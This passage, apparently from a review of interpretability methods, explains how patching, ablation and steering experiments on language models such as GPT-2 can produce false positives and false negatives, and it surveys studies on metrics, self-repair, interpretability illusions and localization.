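Zhang and Nanda ran the same patching experiments with different measures and different ways of corrupting the prompt. One experiment tested where GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, processes a fact about a named subject such as the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues had earlier located this processing at the subject's last token (a token is a word or part of a word). Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle ones. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22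 when they used the logit difference, which means that patching the last token had only slightly more effect than patching the middle ones.

The results also depended on how the prompt was corrupted. Swapping the subject for a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, gave the ratios of 4.33 and 1.22. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens gave 1.74 and 0.77, so by logit difference the middle tokens now mattered more. When the researchers compared layers instead of tokens, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swaps produced the sharper peaks. The researchers recommend swaps because noise gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, but they do not claim that the results with noise are illusory.

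Another experiment used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. A few "negative name mover" heads lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda therefore knew which heads a good method should find.

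When the second "John" was corrupted and the logit difference was the metric, patching single heads detected only one of the three name movers. When the first "John" and "Mary" were changed instead, almost every technique found all three. Changing the second "John" mainly reveals where the network computes which name to output, while changing the two original names reveals where it processes the names themselves. A researcher who tried only the first corruption could have concluded that two important heads were unused.

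Zhang and Nanda also missed one of the negative heads when they measured effects by probability. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head needed a score of −0.027 or lower. But the corrupted network gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, which no patch could lower by more than 0.03. The missed head scored −0.022. They did detect it with the logit difference, which can fall without limit.

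Probabilities exaggerate some effects as well. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising one logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the network's top answer does. In the landmark example, a patch that moved the logit difference from −4 to −0.5 would bring the network most of the way to a correct answer but score zero.

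Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead too. Suppose a patch damages the network so badly that it gives "Paris" and "Rome" equal scores. The logit difference is then 0, and the formula gives (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The patch appears to have restored half the behaviour, although the network no longer distinguishes the two cities. They advise checking each answer's score separately and comparing several measures, because computing another measure takes almost no extra compute once the network has run.

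Researchers also choose how much to edit at once. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL. The largest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the largest obtained by summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. It would be a mistake to credit a group's effect to its middle layer. The gap also suggests that several layers can together achieve something that none of them achieves alone.

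### Information that can be read but is not used

Before researchers edited networks, they often studied them with probes, which are small models that learn to predict some property, such as the language of a text, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may never use that information to produce its output.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested how far the information that can be read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. They studied latent reasoning models, which reason in hidden steps instead of writing out their working. The network feeds its internal state back into itself a few times (six in this study) and then answers. One such model, Coconut, learns by gradually replacing written steps with hidden ones. Another, CODI,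 learns to compress written reasoning into hidden steps.

Earlier researchers had found suggestive patterns in these steps. When Coconut searched for a route through a network of linked concepts, its hidden steps appeared to keep several possible routes open before narrowing them down. When CODI did arithmetic, researchers could translate its hidden steps into words and find intermediate results, as if the model were using those steps as a scratchpad.

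Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in models that lacked the supposed mechanism. One control, the pause model, had the same training schedule as Coconut but used fixed learned tokens in place of the states Coconut feeds back. It showed the same narrowing of routes, and on arithmetic its hidden steps matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. An ordinary model that had learned to write out its reasoning also showed much of CODI's pattern. So the patterns did not show that hidden reasoning had occurred.

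The researchers then removed the hidden steps, so each model had to answer straight after reading the question. They trained a separate model for each task, starting from GPT-2 small. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Route-finding, steps kept | Route-finding, steps removed | Arithmetic, steps kept | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
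| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's hidden steps for route-finding contained a readable and plausible search, yet removing them lowered its score by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Removing the same kind of step in arithmetic lowered the score by 28 points. Reading the steps would not have revealed this difference. The hidden steps made the model with mixed training stages worse at arithmetic, where it scored 8.3 points higher without them.

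These results depend on the network as well as the task. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut and CODI still needed their hidden steps for arithmetic. The model with mixed stages, however, lost 2.3 points without them instead of gaining. The pause model fell from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent. Both networks are small by current standards.

Aswal and colleagues did not conclude that the route-finding steps were inert. They tried restoring patches, and scored them on the whole distribution of possible next words, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

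share restored = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

On route-finding in GPT-2, restoring the full activations at the hidden steps recovered none of the behaviour, while restoring those at the question recovered much of it. On arithmetic, restoring one hidden step helped Coconut and CODI a little, and restoring all of them helped a great deal.

The researchers also amplified parts of the hidden steps. They identified the directions to which the error in the answer was most sensitive and multiplied the activations along them by factors from 0 to 100. On route-finding, multiplying by 0 left accuracy intact, but large factors changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that use is a matter of degree. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the later layers can respond to these directions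 when they are amplified enough. The ablation gives some reason to doubt that the directions contribute anything at their normal size, although a network can also use a component and still lose nothing when it is removed.

### Why removing a used component may change nothing

Suppose a network's output is on whenever component A or component B is on. On an input where both are on, switching off either one leaves the output on because of the other, so neither seems to matter when tested alone. Switching off both turns the output off. The reverse experiment is more informative, because on an input where both are off, switching on either one alone turns the output on.

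If the output needs both A and B, the pattern reverses:

| Edit | Output on if A or B is on | Output on only if A and B are on |
|---|---|---|
| Both on: switch off A | Stays on | Goes off |
| Both on: switch off A and B | Goes off | Goes off |
| Both off: switch on A | Comes on | Stays off |
| Both off: switch on A and B | Comes on | Comes on |

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that restoring patches reveal interchangeable components, while corrupting patches reveal components that work only together. Researchers who try both directions will miss fewer components, but they can still miss some. Suppose the output is on if A and B are both on, or if C and D are. When all four are on, switching off A changes nothing because C and D are enough. When all four are off, switching on A changes nothing because it needs B. Editing A alone on those two inputs therefore won't show that the network uses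 it.

*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for people outside the field, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That may be true, but the examples above show that the component may instead hold information that another component also holds, or only part of what the network needs.

Testing every combination of components is rarely practical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and modern networks are far larger. Researchers therefore need some reason to choose which components to test together. Components may be worth testing together if they behave similarly, such as two heads that attend to the same word, or if patching has an effect in one direction but not the other.

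### Networks that compensate for an edit

Real networks behave somewhat like the network with A or B. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads, which do not normally copy the remaining name to the output but started to when the researchers disabled the regular name movers. A test that disabled only the regular heads would have underestimated their usual contribution.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that when a whole attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage spare capacity. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes. They found this self-repair across the full range of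 text on which the models had trained, not just on specially chosen prompts. The repair was imperfect and varied between prompts, and it sometimes overshot, leaving a larger contribution than the original.

Self-repair usually shrinks a measured effect without hiding it completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from McGrath and colleagues that the compensation was about 0.7 of the original contribution. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and later components make up 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 of that, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.9, so the head looks less than a third as important as it is. Disabling the backup as well would show the full loss of 3. Another option is path patching, in which the edited value reaches only one chosen later component and the others keep their original inputs. If that component is the output, the backup's inputs don't change, and the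 test measures the head's direct contribution.

In all these studies, the compensation followed an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in unedited networks. They measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the activations, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In 5 of the 7 model families they studied, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama 3.1 8B would almost never fall below −0.1. Each layer was therefore undoing part of what the previous layer had added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other.

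When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer cancelled some directions almost one for one and reinforced a smaller set. The researchers suggest that this helps to explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, since the next layer may remove much of a push along a direction that it normally cancels. It would also make a failed steering experiment hard to interpret, because the network might not use the direction at all, or might have used it in the single layer before the correction. But neighbouring layers in GPT-2 did not show the effect, even though GPT-2 small has backup heads, so this correction cannot be the only reason that networks compensate for edits.

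### Causes that single edits miss

Mueller traces these false negatives to the theory of causation behind most editing experiments. On the counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in 1973, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when two causes are present and each is sufficient alone. If two people throw stones at a window and either stone would have broken it, the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. An ablation tests for this dependence, so it will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient alone.

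Mueller adds the less familiar difficulty that one thing can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. In a standard example, a hiker ducks to avoid a rolling boulder and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Mueller thinks most chains of components in a neural network will be like this, because each component receives input from many others.

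A component early in a network may therefore help produce a later one without having a measurable effect on the output. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had studied how the model continues numbered lists, keeping only components that affected the final answer. They found a feature in its fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how this feature arose. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the strength of that feature instead of on the final answer, and found a chain of earlier features. The first responded to particular numbers, the next to sequences of numbers in any order, and later ones only to increasing sequences.

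A researcher can test whether a component affects other components as well as the answer, but testing every pair would produce a list too long to understand. Mueller's search found features for bracketed citations, but these features may reflect only the texts in that sample. To separate general mechanisms from accidents of the data, Mueller recommends using more varied texts and testing on new texts that differ from the originals in controlled ways.

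### When steering works and ablation does not

Danilov and colleagues encountered false negatives when they studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google language model, represents its default helpful assistant character compared with roles that a user assigns to it (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog). They collected 42,500 responses and used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished these roles, and the characters in stories, from the assistant. In a preliminary check, they ablated single features that they already knew were connected to a behaviour, and the behaviour rarely changed. They give no counts for this check, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

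They offer two explanations. A sparse autoencoder may split one thing into several features, so the others still represent it when researchers remove one. They assume that a typical split involves two or three features, based on measurements of other autoencoders. The network also represents the same information at several words in a text, so if researchers remove it at one word, the network can recover it from another.

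Thomson's imaginary mind would give the same result, though Danilov and colleagues do not make this comparison. A researcher who altered its thousands of small abilities one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, although together they produce the entire score.

For this reason, Danilov and colleagues relied on steering. For each feature they generated 72 responses, from 12 prompts, two strengths and three random settings for text generation. Another language model compared these with unsteered responses and described what had changed. On a sample of 191 responses, it found 98 per cent of the effects that a human judge found, and the human agreed with 90 per cent of the effects it reported. The researchers kept a feature only if the effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 responses in two or more of the six combinations of random setting and steering direction.

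One feature that passed was active in 4.3 per cent of the assistant's responses, but in at least 97.5 per cent of the responses for three of the four roles and in all the stories. Steering towards it made the model's writing more literary and its characters more vivid. Steering away from it brought back the assistant's usual manner, so that the model seemed to be an assistant trying to play a character. The change was greatest when the researchers steered away from this feature and a related one together, as one would expect if the two had the same function.

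Danilov and colleagues are right that steering can work despite redundancy. In the network with A or B, switching on A has its effect whether or not B exists. But steering shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour, and at the earliest of the three layers they studied, 72 per cent of random directions also passed their test for a consistent effect. Steering away from a feature also differs from ablating it. Ablation sets the feature's strength to zero, so it does nothing where the feature is already inactive. Steering at *α* = −2 subtracts twice the feature's highest strength everywhere, which pushes the activations far past zero to values that the feature itself never produces.

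To show that the network needs these features to role-play, researchers would have to ablate a whole family of related features at once, at every word where they are active. If the role-playing then stopped, redundancy would explain why the single ablations failed. If it continued, either the family would be incomplete or the network would not depend on those features, even if steering with them had dramatic effects.

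## Checking that the edit changed only what it was meant to change

Patching along a direction changes how far the activations extend in that direction and leaves their orthogonal components unchanged. The edit can still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes relevant variables besides its target. Later layers adapt during training to the activations that earlier layers produce, but an edit can create combinations of activations that never occur otherwise, and nobody knows in advance how the later layers will respond to them.

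### How a patch can open an unused route

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, (x1, x2). The first is +1 when a sentence is French and −1 when it is English, and the second is always 0. The next layer outputs only x2, so the output is always 0 and the network doesn't use the language.

A researcher suspects that the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 represents French, and patches along it from a French sentence, (1, 0), into an English one, (−1, 0):

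1. The French activation extends 1/√2 along *d*, and the English one extends −1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × d = (1, 1).
3. The English activation becomes (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1.

Patching from English into French gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, which looks like further confirmation. But neither number carries the language to the output. The first varies with the language and has no effect, while the second could have an effect but never varies. The diagonal direction mixes the two, so a difference in x1 ends up in x2. Other patches into the English sentence do nothing:

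| What the researcher replaces | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The extent along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It is especially likely when researchers find directions by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as if some chosen variable had changed. This training favors any direction that produces the right output, including a mixed one like the diagonal.

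### The illusion in language models

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences about John giving something to Mary. They looked for a direction representing which of the two names came first, information the model uses to pick the right name. They searched the neurons of an MLP layer, which processes the activations at each word separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read.

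The table gives the share of the logit difference between the two names that each patch removed. At 100 per cent the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. The percentages in brackets are the share of answers that switched to the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
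| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part of it that later layers read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only the part that they do not read | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations have no effect on anything later. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without those dimensions. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there the researchers tested which part the name mover heads read. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect in every comparison. The researchers also found an even more effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random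 numbers, so the effect cannot be evidence of anything the layer had learned.

In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, or when they patched the whole MLP activation. The same can happen when researchers edit a network's weights to change a fact. For a range of middle layers, Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with an intervention along a single direction, and its effect also depended almost entirely on the unreadable part. That would explain why Hase and colleagues had found that these edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores it.

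### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed. They argue that later layers may not read all the variation that inputs cause in activations, so a direction that the network really uses can include a part that those layers cannot read.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues built. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number clearly carries the signal. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching the third number raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the readable part of this direction raises it to 1.8, a fifth of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject a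 direction that does carry the signal.

The example cannot settle the dispute. The readable part is a vector much shorter than 1, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the problem worse, but working through the numbers shows that it restores the full output of 5. However, the output reads only one combination of the three numbers, so the illusory direction has the same readable part once rescaled and passes the test too. Wu and colleagues are still right that an unreadable part does not discredit a direction. But the readable part must also change with the concept, and in the example with French it never does.

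They also criticise the experiments. GPT-2 small gets 91.6 per cent of the name sentences right, so they regard a patch that switches only 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. In their own runs, DAS switched about 4 per cent of answers in the MLP layer and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They add that the share of the logit difference removed can be misleading. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has removed half the difference without changing the answer. But the name sentences start with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components usually share a task, and three with this much influence could together switch the answer.

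The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. DAS could therefore succeed by finding any direction that produced the other prompt's answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that such a direction would work for other facts. The name experiment did not have this fault, since its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

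Neither group disputes that a patch can work through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that cancel each other, but they find this unlikely because a similar pair would have to exist in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components. Both groups accept the direction in the residual stream. Requiring a patch to switch most answers on new examples would have ruled out the doubtful direction in the name task, but would not rule out every direction of this kind.

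### Activations that the network never produces

The network in the French example would never produce the patched activation (0, 1) on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly produce such unnatural activations. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre, even though each number is within its normal range. They prove that patching single numbers will eventually produce such a point unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes.

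They measured how far the edited activations were from natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so they used the distance between those as a baseline. Three common techniques produced distances above this baseline: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and patching along directions found by a version of DAS.

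A departure is harmless to most claims if later layers ignore the directions in which it occurs. It becomes a problem if it activates something that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers, in which a network answers "A" if any of three units in the next layer switches on. The third unit switches on only if h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 is above 0:

| Input | Activation | h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 |
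|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The third unit is therefore always off, and inputs of class A switch on one of the other two. A researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B input. The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The network outputs "A", but only because the third unit has come on. The second B input also produces "A", but through one of the usual units, so the same edit gave the expected answer by two different mechanisms.

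An edit may also cause nothing unusual on the tested inputs but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any departure from natural activations that can affect later layers. They also trained DAS with a penalty that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural ones with the intended properties. In a small artificial network, this reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99 per cent of patches still gave the intended answer. The penalty also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. But a smaller departure does not guarantee that the edit uses the normal mechanism, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to identify harmful departures.

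Liu and Chen (2026) tested several candidate checks in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After an edit produced the expected answer, the researchers could switch the routes off and see whether the answer changed back.

Two measures of distance from the natural activations did badly at identifying edits that had succeeded through a planted route. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the task of choosing "he" or "she", and never above 0.62 on any task (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On the pronoun task, edits that used the wrong mechanism were often closer to the natural activations than edits that used the right one, so a small distance is weak evidence that an edit worked as intended.

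Liu and Chen did better by rerunning each edit with the neurons in later layers held within the ranges seen in natural runs that gave the same answer, and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refinement that considers combinations helped in only some of these cases.

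Since the researchers planted the routes, these scores do not show how often the problem arises naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on neurons leaving their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that the model appeared to use, about 30 per cent of its successes at making verbs agree with their subjects depended on such departures. The problem may be rare in ordinary patching and more common when a search has to work outside the directions that the model uses.

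### Pushing too hard

Steering can cause the same problem just by being too strong. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

A strong steering effect can come entirely from a unit that no test prompt activates. Liu and Chen planted routes in which each hidden unit switches on slightly above the highest value that any test prompt reaches along some direction. Suppose that this maximum is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the unit switches on at 11. Steering to 10.5 leaves it off. Steering to 13 exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation, which in their design shifts the logit difference by about 3.

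Researchers can guard against this by recording the range of natural activations along the direction, then measuring the effect at several strengths. An effect that begins within that range and grows steadily is more likely to reflect how the network ordinarily works. If the effect appears only beyond that range, the network can produce the behaviour when pushed, but may not normally produce it this way. A normal value along one direction can still be part of an abnormal combination, as the disc shows.

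### Comparing one edit with another

Another check is to edit the same component in several ways. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter language model that he had trained to choose chess moves. Like Coconut, the model took hidden steps before answering, in this case four. Kshirsagar compared the unedited model with five versions in which he had edited these steps, both before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded good legal moves. The table shows the percentage of positions in which the model chose a legal move.

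| What filled the four hidden steps | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own states | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed average of such states | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (steps removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| The vector for a padding symbol | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

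The other edits show that the model can do almost as well without its hidden reasoning, but a researcher who had tried only zeros would have concluded that it depends heavily on that reasoning. The model had never received zeros as input, and they disrupted its writing. In the larger test, only 19 per cent of its answers were in a readable format. About 59 per cent of those were legal moves, close to the normal rate, although these may have been easier positions.

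Removing the steps also shortens the input, so Kshirsagar replaced them with a padding symbol to control for length. But the model normally ignores padding, and making it attend to the symbol did more harm than removing the steps altogether, so the control had side effects of its own.

The hidden states hardly changed from one chess position to another (average cosine similarity 0.99), so they contained little information about the board for an edit to remove. That fits Kshirsagar's conclusion that legal play does not depend on their content. But he trained each version only once, and the model matched a chess engine's best move about 10 per cent of the time, roughly what random legal moves would achieve. Hidden steps might matter more in a model that plays well.

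Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a mathematics model that Yang and colleagues studied in a similar way. On problems that Switch had solved using hidden steps, replacing those steps with zeros lowered its accuracy from 100 to 33.3 per cent, while skipping them lowered it by 19 points and replacing them with random vectors by 9.5. Yang and colleagues concluded that the steps contribute to the model's answers. Both conclusions may be right about their own models, since random vectors reduced the chess model's score by only about one point. But Yang and colleagues tested only problems that the model had already solved, so any disturbance could only lower the score.

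### A short list of checks

Researchers seldom state what they are assuming when they read an edit as evidence. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumption that a patch does not activate dormant circuits, and found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of the 10 interpretability papers they audited. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. Several checks can put the assumption to the test:

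- Patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction. If only the direction has an effect, the patch may have opened an unused route, or separated two signals that normally cancel.
- Remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, rescale what is left to length 1 and patch again. A large fall in the effect suggests that the readable part does not normally vary with the concept.
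- Compare the edited activations with natural ones, using the difference between two natural samples as a baseline. A large departure calls for further tests, but a small one does not show that the edit used the normal mechanism.
- Hold later neurons within their natural ranges and repeat the edit. If the effect disappears, it depended on activity that does not normally accompany that answer.
- Increase the strength in steps, starting well within the normal range. This reveals effects that appear only when the network is overdriven.
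- Try several replacement values, such as an average, a value from another input and a random vector of the same size. If only one of them has an effect, the cause may be that particular value.
- Test the edit on new inputs and measure outputs that should not change. This can reveal a direction that works only on the examples used to find it, or an edit that damages the network's output in general.

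## Comparing the component with random and rival ones

An edit can have a large effect, leave other behaviour unchanged and keep the activations within their normal range, and still be poor evidence that the component is special, because editing another component might have worked just as well. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rotated factors, which fitted the scores as well as the originals did. Interpretability researchers who have repeated an edit on other components have often found such rivals, although the results depend heavily on the kind of edit and on the measure.

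### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, the restoring patch that Meng and colleagues had used, with noise on the subject's tokens and a few neighbouring layers restored at a time. The share of the right answer's probability that returns is the tracing effect. The researchers then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer instead. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

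rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here *p* is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.01 to 0.96 scores 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96.

The tracing effect hardly predicted the rewrite score, although editing a particular layer should work best if the fact is stored there. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

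Those percentages need care because the average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. The last layer probably accounts for much of the variation that the choice of layer explains. Still, an edit that works at almost every layer is weak evidence about any particular one. The near-zero relationship also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero.

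Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. The last version matched tracing most closely, and in it the tracing effect and the layer together explained about 3 per cent more of the variance than the layer alone. In the other versions, the tracing effect added about half as much or less.

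Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has accumulated in others. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it tests where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing tests where a change would alter its answer, and the two places may differ. If that is right, researchers who want to confirm a location would at least have to show that an edit works better there than elsewhere.

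### Truthful answers from random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025) made that comparison for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, starting from inference-time intervention, a steering method developed by Li and colleagues. The method uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each of these heads along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers.

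This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Wang and Veitch repeated it with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many researchers would have stopped after passing this random control.

Wang and Veitch suspected that the control was unfair. The probe and the steering direction both come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a poor direction. A fairer contest would give every set of heads the best edit possible. They therefore let training find the edit, by raising the probability of true answers relative to false ones. It changes the activations *r* that leave a layer to

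r′ = r + (a · o) W b

where *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, *W* is the matrix through which the heads write to the residual stream, and *a* and *b* are learned. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers set *b* to zero for all the others.

With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the same training applied to every head, which Wang and Veitch treated as the best result available. The random heads often did as well too, including the sets that had failed under the usual edit. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them also matched the full training, though none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the 24 were representative, between about 95 and 415 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness alone, so no single head can be the one place where it resides.

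How damaging this is depends on what the researchers claimed about the heads. The usual edit can use only a difference between true and false answers that a head already shows. The trained edit learns what to write from 6,560 pairs of answers, so it can create a behaviour in a head that previously played no part in that behaviour. Also, as Wang and Veitch describe the method, they restricted which heads the edit writes to, but its strength, a · o, still depends on all 32 heads in the layer, so even the single-head edits could use information from the other 31.

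The experiment therefore shows that being able to control truthfulness by editing certain heads doesn't establish that truthfulness is located there. The 16 heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than by what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it says, but they don't consider the evidence rigorous. Neither edit shows whether the unedited model relies on these heads when it answers truthfully. To find out, researchers would have to ablate them and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads.

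Someone who wants to make the model more truthful may not care that hundreds of heads would work, but this should matter a great deal to someone who hopes to monitor its truthfulness by watching 16 heads, since a change in any of the others could alter the answers.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A direction has even more rivals than a head does, because a layer contains infinitely many directions. Most of the random directions that Danilov and colleagues tried at one layer passed their steering test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how well a whole dictionary of random directions would do.

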